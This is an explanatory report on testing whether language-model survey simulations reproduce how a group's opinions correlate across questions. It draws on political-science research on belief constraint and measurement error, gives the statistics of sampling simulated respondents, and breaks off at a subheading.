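# Testing whether language models reproduce how a group's opinions correlate across survey questions

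## What does this test ask that question-by-question comparison does not?

Researchers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to simulate opinion surveys. They describe a person or group to the model, ask it survey questions and use its answers in place of real people's. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) mention using such simulations to try out a questionnaire before real respondents see it and to anticipate how the public will react to a message. The usual check compares the simulation with a real survey one question at a time. If 62 percent of a group favour a carbon tax, about 62 percent of the simulated answers should favour it too. A newer test also compares how answers to different questions correlate. If people who favour the carbon tax are more likely than others to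 favour stricter rules for banks, the same should be true of the simulated respondents.

Two policies and 100 people are enough to show the difference. Suppose 50 of them support policy A and 50 support policy B. Those totals fit many populations, among them these:

| Population | Support both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
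| Opposed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −1 |

A question's *marginal distribution* is the share of the group choosing each answer. It is 50/50 for both policies in every row. The *joint distribution* is the share of the group giving each combination of answers, and no two rows have the same one.

The last column condenses the joint distribution into a single number, the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For two yes-or-no questions it is

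$$r = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\;p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares supporting each policy and $p_{AB}$ is the share supporting both. The product $p_A\,p_B$, here 0.25, is the share that would support both if the two opinions had nothing to do with each other. In the bundled population the actual share is 0.5, so the correlation is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.25 = 1. In the unrelated population it is exactly 0.25, which gives 0, and in the opposed population it is 0, which gives −1. A politician who puts both policies into one bill would find 50 people who like all of it in the bundled population, 25 in the unrelated one and nobody in the opposed one.

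Real questionnaires are longer. One of the surveys that Bang and colleagues use has 14 questions on five subjects, including climate policy, taxes and veterans' care. A *correlation matrix* is a square table with a row and a column for each question, and each cell gives the correlation between the row's question and the column's question. Fourteen questions make 91 different pairs. The pattern in that table is the group's *opinion structure*. Researchers use the matrix because they don't have enough data to estimate the full joint distribution. With seven options per question, there are about 678 billion ways to fill in the form, and the survey had 622 respondents. The matrix leaves out some of the information in the joint distribution. Suppose that people in the unrelated population support a third policy exactly when they support one of A and B but not both. Every pair of questions then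 has a correlation of zero, although any two answers determine the third.

### Drawing opinions from a model

The common technique is persona prompting, in which the researcher puts a description of a person or group (a *persona*) into the prompt, the text the model receives, and asks the model to answer as that person or group would. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried three wordings. One showed the model a multiple-choice question about, say, party affiliation with the answer already filled in, another gave the same fact in a short free-text biography, and the third told the model to pretend to be a Democrat. Personas can also be more detailed, such as Bang and colleagues' example of a "45-year-old White man" who is a strong Republican.

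*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field's methods, describes two ways to obtain a language model's answer to a survey question. The first uses the probability the model assigns to every possible next piece of text. A researcher ends the prompt just before the answer, looks up the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to one. The second is to let the model write its answer, repeatedly if necessary, and count the results. The review cites evidence that the two methods can disagree.

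With either method, a prompt that names only a group yields a separate distribution for each question, with no information about which answers belong to the same person. Linking answers requires *simulated respondents*, each consisting of one persona's full set of answers to the questionnaire. Bang and colleagues created one for every real person in their test samples by giving the model that person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then drawing one answer per question. With their two open models, they drew the answers to different questions separately, so any correlation across the simulated group had to come from differences between the personas. A hundred copies of one persona sampled this way would resemble the unrelated population, apart from chance differences, whatever the real group is like.

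### Full marks for all three populations

Santurkar and colleagues did much to establish the question-by-question comparison with OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, together with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. For each question they measure how far the model's distribution lies from the group's. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps along the answer scale that they would have to travel. With $W_q$ for that distance on question $q$ and $N_q$ for the number of options, the score is

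$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

which is 1 for a perfect match on every question in the set $Q$. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same for countries. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys. They use another distance, but they too compute it for each question and then average.

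Suppose a model answers 50/50 on both policies. The formula compares answers one question at a time, so the model's distance from each of the three populations is zero on each question, and it scores 1 against all of them. It would still score 1 if each simulated respondent supported both policies or neither and the real group were the opposed population.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) still uses this kind of scoring. It tests reward models, which grade the outputs of other models during training, and finds that agreement depends mainly on the reward model and much less on the demographic group. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) report that most studies generate and score answers one question at a time. They call agreement on marginal distributions "a low bar for success" and propose also comparing correlation matrices because, they argue, a representative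 model has to capture how a population's opinions relate to one another.

### Matching a group and tracking it

The second comparison is also useful because a model's answers can agree closely with a group's without containing any information about that group. For example, a model that answers 50/50 to every yes-or-no question, whatever the persona, scores 0.95 on the OpinionQA measure against a group that splits 55 to 45, and 0.70 against a group that splits 80 to 20. The first score is higher only because that group is more evenly divided.

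Something close to this happened in practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. After the researchers averaged over all orderings of the options to remove that bias, models without instruction training spread their answers almost evenly across the options on every question. The models therefore appeared to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread. The pattern also held on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had found such models closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and those groups' answers were the most evenly spread in their categories.

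A *coincidental match* is agreement between a model's answers and a group's that does not come from tracking the group. *Group tracking* means the model's answers for a group depend on what that group thinks, so they would differ if its opinions differed. A score on one survey measures only how close the two sets of answers are, not whether the model's answers would change if the group's opinions did.

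When a prompt asks a model to answer as a member of a group, the model may reproduce a stereotype of that group. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent of the time without a persona and 73.9 percent of the time when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer. About 31 percent of Russians gave that answer, so the persona moved the model's answers further from those of Russians.

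A persona can also improve the score for the wrong reason. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate texts on five-point scales, with and without a demographic profile, and compared the results with the ratings of real people from each group. Without a profile, the models rated workplace emails as less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 where people averaged 0.58. Profiles tended to raise the ratings, and the larger the increase, the better the agreement. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differs from other people. Asian raters, for example, found the emails slightly less polite than average, while the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. Most of the gain came from correcting an error that the models made for every group. Instruction-trained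 models already rated the offensiveness of online comments too high, so the same upward shift made agreement worse there. These are ratings of texts, not opinions on policy, but the models are recent, and the instruction-trained ones concentrate their answers on one or two options. The uniform default that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described therefore no longer fits such models, but a profile can still improve agreement by luck when it happens to offset a general error.

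The most direct check is to change the group in the prompt and see how much the answers change. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, by replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt with another one. The swap brought the predicted answers closer to the new group's real ones by about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In an instruction-trained version of the model, the effect was 3.9 percent of the error. This is a single-author preprint on one small model, and it would be rash to apply the figure to larger ones. But it shows that a model's answers may depend little on the group even when the prompt describes that group in full.

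### Why correlations are harder to match by accident

A model whose default answers happen to lie near the group's can score well on single questions, but that does not help it reproduce correlations. If its answers ignore the persona and the researcher draws them separately, the correlations are all zero, and the model fails wherever the real opinions are linked. One of the baselines in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) builds artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. Apart from sampling error, this baseline matches every marginal distribution but has no correlations between questions, so its overall score shows how well a model can do with correct marginals alone.

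Answering differently for different personas is not enough for a model to get the correlations right. Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in their simulated groups as among real people. To pass the test, a model has to get dozens of correlations about right, some strong and many weak, and it can't do that by defaulting to central or evenly spread answers. Passing therefore makes it more likely, but not certain, that the model has information about the particular group. The 91 correlations in a 14-question survey are not independent, because a few underlying attitudes may produce most of them, and a model could reproduce a structure that many groups share without knowing anything about the one in question.

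Correlations between answers matter in their own right to anyone who uses a model to speak for a group. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, point out that a simulation can produce the right number of people who are satisfied with their lives and the right number who are happy, yet assign the two answers to the wrong individuals. Anyone who then sorts the respondents into types will find types that do not exist. Correlations also matter for decisions that rest on several answers. In a pricing exercise, Huang and colleagues estimate demand from how often people buy and how much they last paid, and the best price depends on whether frequent buyers also pay more.

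Whether a model tracks a group's opinions or matches them by luck matters most when there is no survey to check its answers against, which is often why people use a model. If the model tracks the group, its success on twenty questions is some reason to trust it on another question, or on the same twenty after the group's opinions change. If the match is a coincidence, users have no such reason, and after opinions change they would keep reporting the old answers as the group's, with nothing in the output to reveal the error.

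What the test can establish depends on how strongly real people's opinions correlate across questions, which the political scientist Philip Converse called constraint, and on how one measures the fit between two correlation matrices. After discussing both, the report covers how models have scored and attempts to improve them with better personas and training on survey data. It ends with whether a model could pass without reflecting the group's opinions.

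## How strongly are people's own opinions linked across issues?

In surveys, most people's opinions on different political issues correlate only weakly. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over how much these weak correlations reflect people's actual opinions and how much they result from the surveys themselves. This matters for testing language models because simulated respondents have to reproduce the survey correlations. The dispute began when Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, compared ordinary Americans with candidates for Congress.

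Converse used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. In his example, a person who opposes expanding Social Security is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalised industry, federal aid to education and sharply progressive taxes. Constraint is a matter of degree, and a correlation across a sample measures its average strength. Converse also used the word for how beliefs change over time, when a person who revises one belief feels compelled to revise another. A single survey can measure constraint only in the first sense.

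### Why opinions go together

Converse thought logic was the least important source of constraint among a person's beliefs, psychology was more important and society was the most important. Taxes, spending and the budget balance are logically linked, since nobody can consistently want to spend more, collect less and reduce the deficit. But logic affects people's answers only if they consider the three together, and many did not. American adults who wanted more welfare services also tended to insist more on cutting taxes. Converse also cites an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, yet when the students answered it again a week later, they contradicted themselves less. Converse inferred that merely thinking about a subject ties together a person's beliefs about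 it, and politicians think about politics far more often than voters do.

Psychological constraint comes from broad principles, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, from which more specific opinions seem to follow. These opinions seldom follow strictly, and other people combine the same ideas differently. The Shakers, a religious community, dressed plainly and kept apart from the world like the Amish, but unlike the Amish they prized machinery and built a prototype of the washing machine.

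Converse gives two origins for social constraint. First, people in the same social position share interests and information, so the attitudes that suit their position tend to occur together. Second, a very small number of people combine ideas into packages, and everyone else who hears of them receives them already packaged. A person can therefore learn *what goes with what* without learning why. Converse expected a very large majority of Americans to know that Communists were atheists, but no more than a quarter even to try to explain why. The packages also change over time. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had had important allies on the urban left.

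If constraint depends on receiving the packages, it should be strong among politicians and weak among people who hear little about politics.

### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse tested this with two surveys from 1958, one of candidates for Congress and one of the national electorate. Both included comparable questions on four domestic issues (jobs, aid to education, housing and fair employment) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments and isolationism), as well as party preference. He used a measure for ranked answers that is related to the correlation defined earlier and also runs from −1 to 1. The averages below are taken without regard to sign.

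| | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Average between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Average between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Average between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Jobs and aid to education | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Jobs and housing | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Aid to education and involvement abroad | 0.35 | −0.17 |

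On average, two questions on the same subject were no more closely linked among the public than two questions on different subjects were among the candidates. Converse concluded that the public's correlation matrix had almost no organisation, although it did contain some strong links. Voters who wanted the government to guarantee jobs usually also wanted federal aid to education, but voters' views on jobs were almost unrelated to their views on housing.

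The last row shows that the public's correlations differed from the candidates' in direction as well as strength. Candidates who favoured aid to education tended to favour involvement abroad, but among voters the correlation was negative. Assuming no link would therefore have predicted voters' opinions better than assuming the candidates' link. Converse observed that anyone who followed the newspapers could have guessed the sign of nearly every correlation in the candidates' matrix, and he warned against applying the same guesses to the public.

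Politically sophisticated people were a small minority in the survey of the public. In interviews from 1956, voters described in their own words what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. Only 2.5 percent of the sample relied on an abstract scale such as liberal and conservative, and another 9 percent mentioned one without depending on it much. The largest category, 42 percent, judged parties by how they treated particular groups, such as farmers or workers. Another 22.5 percent gave answers with no policy content. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich, yet he wanted to leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if the question had told him what good Socialists were supposed to think.

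### Answers that change between interviews

Correlations could also be weak across a sample if each person held a coherent set of opinions but combined them in an unusual way, because the individual patterns would cancel out. People with firm but unusual opinions should repeat them when asked again, so Converse used interviews in which researchers had asked the same people the same questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. From voting records, Converse estimated that about 90% of members of Congress would have given the same answer twice.

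The timing of the changes seemed to him even more telling. People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had changed their minds gradually, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart. Converse proposed instead that some people hold a fixed opinion on an issue and the rest answer at random. If a share $s$ has a fixed opinion and everyone else in effect tosses a coin, the share that comes down on the same side twice is

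$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If 13 in 20 were on the same side, $s$ would be 0.3, so fewer than a third of the public would have a real opinion on a typical issue. Converse claimed a nearly perfect fit only for the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Answers to the other questions departed somewhat from the model, and he put this down to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

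### Noise in the question

Christopher Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), explained the same instability differently. He argued that people may have steady opinions but give varying answers because the questions are vague. Someone who favours moderate government involvement in housing may choose one option this year and the one next to it two years later without having changed their mind. The timing of the changes also fits this explanation, because if each answer consists of a fixed opinion plus fresh random error, answers four years apart agree just as well as answers two years apart.

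Random error also weakens correlations between different questions, and a short derivation shows by how much. Write each answer as a true opinion plus an error, $x = T_x + e_x$ and $y = T_y + e_y$, and suppose that the errors are unrelated to the opinions and to each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, which measures how far two answers vary together, so $\operatorname{cov}(x,y) = \operatorname{cov}(T_x,T_y)$. But they do make each answer vary more. The *reliability* of a question is the share of the variance in its answers that comes from true opinions, $\rho_x = \operatorname{var}(T_x)/\operatorname{var}(x)$. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances, so

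$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(T_x,T_y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(x)\operatorname{var}(y)}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. If two opinions have a true correlation of 0.4 and each question has a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2.

Researchers usually estimate reliability by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the answers. This *test-retest reliability* equals $\rho$ if true opinions stay the same. Realistic amounts of noise could account for much of the gap between Converse's candidates and voters. If both groups had the same true correlations and the candidates answered without error, the public's average of 0.23 on domestic issues, compared with the candidates' 0.53, would require a reliability of 0.23/0.53, or about 0.43. This is only a rough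 guide, since his coefficients are of a different kind, but single questions on economic policy in an American survey of 1972 and 1976 also had an average test-retest reliability of 0.43. Attenuation cannot explain everything in his table, because it shrinks correlations towards zero without changing their sign, and the correlation between aid to education and involvement abroad was positive among candidates but negative among voters.

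Converse had anticipated the complaint about bad questions. He found people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted in their interviews and looked at how they answered the standard question on it. Their answers were much more stable, nearly as stable as people's party loyalties. The same wording therefore worked well for people who cared about the issue.

### What averaging does

In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the argument that measurement error makes people's opinions look less stable than they are. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, so if people do have steady opinions, their averages should be steadier than their answers to any single question. The researchers found that stability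 rose with each question they added and came close to that of party identification, one of the most stable attitudes that political surveys measure. They concluded that the public's policy preferences are stable and well structured.

Averaging raises estimates of constraint in the same way. Suppose that questions within each of two subjects correlate at $c$ and questions from different subjects at $b$. If a researcher averages $k$ questions on each subject, the two averages correlate at

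$$\frac{k\,b}{1+(k-1)\,c}$$

With $c$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0.1, the correlation between the subjects rises from 0.1 for single questions to 0.36 for averages of ten, even though people's answers are the same. Some of what averaging cancels out is error, and the rest may be real opinion about a particular policy that a person's general outlook doesn't predict, such as a free-marketeer's support for public housing. The average describes someone's outlook on a subject better than a single answer does, but it loses information about their individual opinions.

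Averages can also make inconsistent people look moderate. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, note that people who don't know where the parties stand give more extreme answers to single questions than better-informed people. But some of these answers are on the left and others on the right, so their average is near the middle.

Freeder and colleagues mainly object that averaging removes randomness whatever its cause. An answer may vary because the question is vague, because the respondent is ambivalent, or because the respondent has no opinion and picks something. Averaging over more questions reduces all three kinds of variation, so the greater stability of averages cannot show that vague questions caused the instability. The same problem affects any correction that divides by a test-retest reliability. If half of a group guesses, the reliability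 will be low, and the corrected correlation will describe the group as if the guessers had real opinions.

### Political attention

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how a person can have real thoughts about an issue and still give unstable answers. In his model, people mostly hold *considerations* rather than finished opinions. These are reasons for leaning one way or the other, picked up from politicians and the news, and people answer a survey question using whichever ones come to mind at the time. Someone who has absorbed arguments on both sides may therefore support a policy in one interview and oppose it in the next.

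Attention to politics affects both how many arguments people receive and which ones they accept. People who follow politics receive more arguments and can tell which side each comes from, so they reject those that conflict with their own leanings. Their remaining considerations mostly point the same way, and their answers are stable. Less attentive people receive fewer arguments but accept more of them, because they don't recognise when an argument conflicts with their other views.

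The effect of attention on opinion also depends on whether political leaders agree. Zaller found that early in the Vietnam War, when leaders of both parties backed it, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives both tended to support the war more than inattentive people did. After the leaders split, attentive liberals and conservatives moved apart. Constraint should therefore be strongest among attentive people and on issues that divide the parties. This makes a group's overall correlation depend heavily on how many of its members pay attention. If two opinions correlate at 0.6 among the attentive 30 percent of a group and not at all among the rest, and both parts have the same mean and variance on each question, the group's correlation is 0.18.

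Comparing people who know more and less about politics is one way to separate noise in the questions from noise in the opinions. Vague wording should affect everyone's answers, whereas weak opinions should be more common among people who know little about politics. For decades this comparison gave mixed results. In the 1972–76 survey, for example, Freeder and colleagues averaged four economic questions and found that the correlation over time was only slightly higher in the most knowledgeable fifth of respondents (0.67) than in the least knowledgeable fifth (0.57).

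They argue that earlier researchers had tested the wrong knowledge, because a person can name the chief justice without knowing which party favours government health insurance. To measure whether respondents knew which positions go with which party, they checked whether respondents placed the more liberal candidate or party to the left of its rival on each issue, in both interviews. In the 1972–76 survey, the correlation between people's opinions over time was 0.88 for those who did so on all four issues and 0.36 for those who failed on all four. Across six such comparisons from the United States and Britain, the averages were 0.82 and 0.34. Adding more questions to the scale raised the correlation very little for people who did not know the parties' positions.

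The result holds up against several objections. Better-informed respondents had more spread-out opinions, which raises a correlation by itself, but other measures of stability gave similar results. The same person was also more stable on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they did not, so the result does not simply reflect some people filling in surveys more carefully. Knowledge alone was not enough, since on most issues people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it had unstable views. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. They allow that some questions are easier, and even people who could not place the parties had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing to desegregate schools. Most of their averaged scales concern economic policy, and they do not claim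 to know how much instability is still due to poor questions.

Their evidence makes it hard to attribute most of the instability to the questions, but the dispute continues. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* uses American surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s that each interviewed the same people repeatedly, and a statistical model designed to separate attitudes from the effects of measurement. It reports surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods, among both sophisticated and unsophisticated people. Freeder and colleagues object that statistical corrections treat randomness from any source as measurement error, and their objection seems to apply to this method too.

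Both kinds of noise weaken the measured correlations between issues. If two issues have a true correlation of 0.4, and we treat the test-retest correlations of 0.82 and 0.34 as reliabilities, the survey would show a correlation of about 0.33 among people who know the parties' positions and 0.14 among people who do not. Two groups can therefore have visibly different correlation matrices even when the same underlying attitudes connect their opinions.

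### Parties sorted faster than opinions

The American parties have moved much further apart since Converse's surveys, but voters' opinions became only slightly more correlated across issues between 1972 and 2004. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) measured this using the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters. Correlations between pairs of issues rose by about 0.02 per decade, or about 0.06 over the whole period. The correlations of issues with party identification and ideology rose more than twice as fast. Baldassarri and Gelman's explanation is that as the parties grew more distinct, people changed their party to suit their opinions more than they changed their opinions.

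People's opinions can become more correlated with their party without becoming more correlated with each other. Suppose that, of 200 people, 50 support both policy A and policy B, 50 support only A, 50 support only B and 50 support neither, so the two opinions have zero correlation. Each of these four sets is split evenly between two parties, so party isn't correlated with either opinion. Then everyone who supports both policies joins one party, everyone who supports neither joins the other, and nobody else changes party. Party now has a correlation of 0.5 with support for each policy, but the correlation between the two opinions is still zero because nobody has changed an opinion.

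This matters for a simulation that relies on the party named in the persona. Suppose a model gives the right share of support for each policy within each party, and the researcher draws each respondent's two answers separately. Every marginal distribution and each policy's correlation with party are then right, but the two policies correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 among the simulated respondents, rather than zero, as among the real people. Only about 75 of the 200 simulated respondents side with one party on one policy and the other party on the second, compared with 100 of the real people.

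Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy extended Baldassarri and Gelman's analysis to 2016 and found that the correlations between issues rose markedly after 2004. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* also reports more ideological structure in later surveys than in earlier ones. Better measurement is unlikely to explain the increase, because the paper finds similar stability in all three periods. If reliability stays the same and the observed correlations rise, the attenuation formula implies that the true correlations have risen too. In the Niskanen Center's *The American Public’s Growing Ideological Sophistication*, an interview about this research, one speaker worries that people now cluster so firmly on the left and right that more unusual combinations of opinion are disappearing. Baldassarri and Gelman's figures still describe the period up to 2004 well, but they are poor estimates of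 today's correlations.

### One structure or several

A correlation computed across a whole population can hide groups whose opinions are linked in opposite ways. Among 200 people, for example, 50 might support both of two policies, 50 neither, 50 only the first and 50 only the second. The correlation is 1 among the 100 who support both or neither and −1 among the 100 who support exactly one, but it is zero overall, and the combined answers are the same as if the two opinions were unrelated.

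The sociologist Amir Goldberg introduced *relational class analysis*, a method for finding such groups, in a 2011 study of musical taste. The method compares how each pair of respondents' answers rise and fall from one question to the next, then divides the sample into classes of people with similar patterns. Two people can belong to the same class even if they disagree on every question. For example, a consistent liberal and a consistent conservative share a class because both treat the same opinions as going together.

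Delia Baldassarri and Goldberg applied the method to American voters in *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics* (2014) and found three classes, which they called ideologues, agnostics and alternatives. Ideologues held the usual liberal or conservative combinations of opinions. Agnostics' opinions were only weakly linked. Alternatives were conservative on moral questions and liberal on economic ones, or the reverse. Knowing an alternative's view on abortion therefore helps to predict their view on taxes, but the prediction is the opposite of what one would expect from party platforms. Income, education and religiosity helped to explain which class a person belonged to. Over time, the ideologues' opinions became more closely aligned, while the alternatives moved further from both parties' programmes.

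Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey came to a different conclusion in *Belief Network Analysis* (2017). They treated opinions as points in a network, connected by their correlations, and looked for the most central ones. If people derive several opinions from one source, such as their identity as liberals or conservatives, each opinion correlates more strongly with that source than with the other opinions, so the source sits at the centre of the network. In survey data from 2000, political identity was at the centre. They also compared 44 demographic groups and found that the groups differed in how strongly their opinions were connected, but not in what connected them.

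The two findings could be compatible, because the classes that Baldassarri and Goldberg found cut across demographic groups, so comparing demographic groups could miss them. But they have different consequences for simulating a group. If Boutyline and Vaisey are right, one liberal-to-conservative pattern describes all groups fairly well once its strength is adjusted for each. The correlations would then have much the same signs and ranking in every group, so a model would also have to get their strength right to show that it tracks the group. If Baldassarri and Goldberg are right, the single pattern is wrong for a substantial part of the population, and even a correct correlation matrix for the whole group would not show that a model had simulated the right kinds of people within it.

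### A loose and moving target

A simulation of single survey answers has to match the correlations between single answers. Correlations between averages, or correlations corrected for unreliability, are higher, so a simulation that reproduced those would be more consistent than the survey answers. A model that answered with each persona's true opinion and no random error would show a correlation of 0.4 where the survey, with reliabilities of 0.5, shows 0.2. Some of the excess consistency that Bang and colleagues found in simulated groups could therefore come from missing random error and not from misrepresenting the group's opinions. A researcher with test-retest data for the questions can check this by adding a realistic amount of random error to the simulated answers.

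The survey also has to cover the group being simulated, at about the right date. Compared with correlations from before 2004, an accurate simulation of today's Americans would probably seem to link opinions too strongly. A simulation of the general public would seem to link them too weakly if the survey had sampled unusually attentive people.

A researcher also cannot judge a simulated group by how sensible its combinations of opinions seem. Educated observers expect people to combine opinions the way politicians and newspapers do, and Converse's candidates fit that expectation much better than his voters did. A simulated electorate with the candidates' average correlation of 0.53 on domestic issues would have looked quite plausible, but it would have been further from the real electorate's average of 0.23 than a simulation in which answers to different questions were unrelated.

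## How is the test carried out?

A researcher picks a group and a questionnaire, collects answers from people and from a model, computes a correlation matrix for each, and measures how much the two matrices differ. The result means little without knowing how shuffled answers and a second sample of real people would score. Most of these steps are standard survey statistics. The most important choice is how to link a model's answers to different questions, because one common procedure produces correlations of zero regardless of what the model has learned.

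### The group and the questions

Every question has to go to the same people, because calculating a correlation requires both answers from each person. Large surveys often put a question to only part of their sample. Bang and colleagues took their data from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American academic survey, and used the 856 respondents who had been asked all 12 of their questions.

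The questions should cover several subjects. If they all concern one subject, a model can do well by noticing that two questions are nearly the same. Correlations between answers on different subjects (cross-domain correlations) are harder to guess from the wording. Williams and colleagues took 193 questions from the World Values Survey and kept only those that apply in every country surveyed and don't depend on an earlier answer.

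The correlations that the model has to match depend on the group being simulated. Views on taxes and climate correlate among Americans partly because Democrats and Republicans differ on both. A sample of Republicans lacks that difference, so a simulation of Republicans should be compared with a correlation matrix computed only from Republicans' answers. The matrix should also leave out questions that the persona already answers. If the prompt describes someone as conservative, for example, the model's answer to a question about ideology just repeats the prompt.

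### Linking the model's answers

The simplest procedure is to draw each of a persona's answers separately, as Bang and colleagues do with their open models. Williams and colleagues do the same with one prompt for each of ten groups, drawing 500 answers to each question per group.

Call the persona $P$ and the answers to two questions $X$ and $Y$. Let $\mu_X(P)$ and $\mu_Y(P)$ be the average answers the model would give as that persona. The two draws are independent once the persona is fixed, so for any one persona the average of the product $XY$ is $\mu_X(P)\,\mu_Y(P)$. Averaging over all personas gives

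$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{cov}(X,Y) &= E[XY] - E[X]\,E[Y] \\ &= E[\mu_X(P)\,\mu_Y(P)] - E[\mu_X(P)]\,E[\mu_Y(P)] \\ &= \operatorname{cov}\big(\mu_X(P),\,\mu_Y(P)\big)\end{aligned}$$

The covariance of two answers therefore equals the covariance of the personas' expected answers. If the researcher uses one prompt for the whole group, the expected answers don't vary, so the covariance is zero. The model may contain the information that nearly everyone who supports one policy also supports another, but the answers produced this way won't reflect it.

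Answers become correlated again when the personas vary, but the correlations can be wrong. In the earlier example of voters who changed party, two unrelated opinions looked linked. A real link can also look too weak. Suppose that half the personas are Democrats and half are Republicans, and that the model gives Democrats an 80 percent chance of supporting each of two policies and Republicans a 20 percent chance. The expected answers have a covariance of 0.09 and each answer has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.36. Among real people, supporters of one policy may be especially likely to support the other even within their own party. If the correlation within each party were 0.5, the correlation across the whole sample would be 0.68, but the model's would still be 0.36 even if its percentages for both parties were exactly right.

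The personas also need realistic combinations of traits. Copying each persona's traits from a real respondent preserves links such as the one between education and party. Assigning each trait at random would remove any correlation between opinions that those links produce.

Random variation in a persona's answers weakens the correlations further, as it does with human answers, an effect called attenuation. If differences between personas account for only a quarter of the variance on each of two questions, the correlation between them can't exceed 0.25.

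To produce correlations within a single persona, the model needs access to its earlier answers. Williams and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own procedure: the researcher makes each answer depend on the ones before it. The probability of a completed questionnaire with $J$ questions is then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_J \mid P) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\,P)$$

Any joint distribution has this form, so the procedure no longer restricts the correlations. A hundred copies of one persona could split into 50 who support both policies and 50 who support neither.

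Putting all the questions into one call has a similar effect, because a language model writes its answers one after another and each depends on the text before it. Bang and colleagues do this with GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed OpenAI model, because the interface they used does not reveal answer probabilities. In a single call, the later questions are also in the prompt from the start, unlike when the researcher adds them one by one. With either method, the order of the questions can affect the answers, and a model may stay closer to its own earlier answers than a person would. Varying the order across simulated respondents would show how much it matters. Because GPT-6.1-Sol answered everything in one call and the open models answered each question separately, a difference in their correlations may come from the procedure.

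Once earlier answers can influence later ones, the covariance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{cov}(X,Y) = E\big[\operatorname{cov}(X,Y \mid P)\big] + \operatorname{cov}\big(\mu_X(P),\,\mu_Y(P)\big)$$

The added term is the average covariance within a persona. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) isolates it approximately in a simulation of people who have had an abortion. The paper uses linear regression to predict each score from all the persona's traits, such as age, religion and education, and then correlates the parts of the scores that the traits do not predict. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, also compare constraint before and after accounting for persona traits, for both people and models. Correlations can remain among people's answers, but those among the model's answers should be close to zero if the researcher drew the answers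 separately, except where the regression misses an effect of the traits.

### Within groups and between groups

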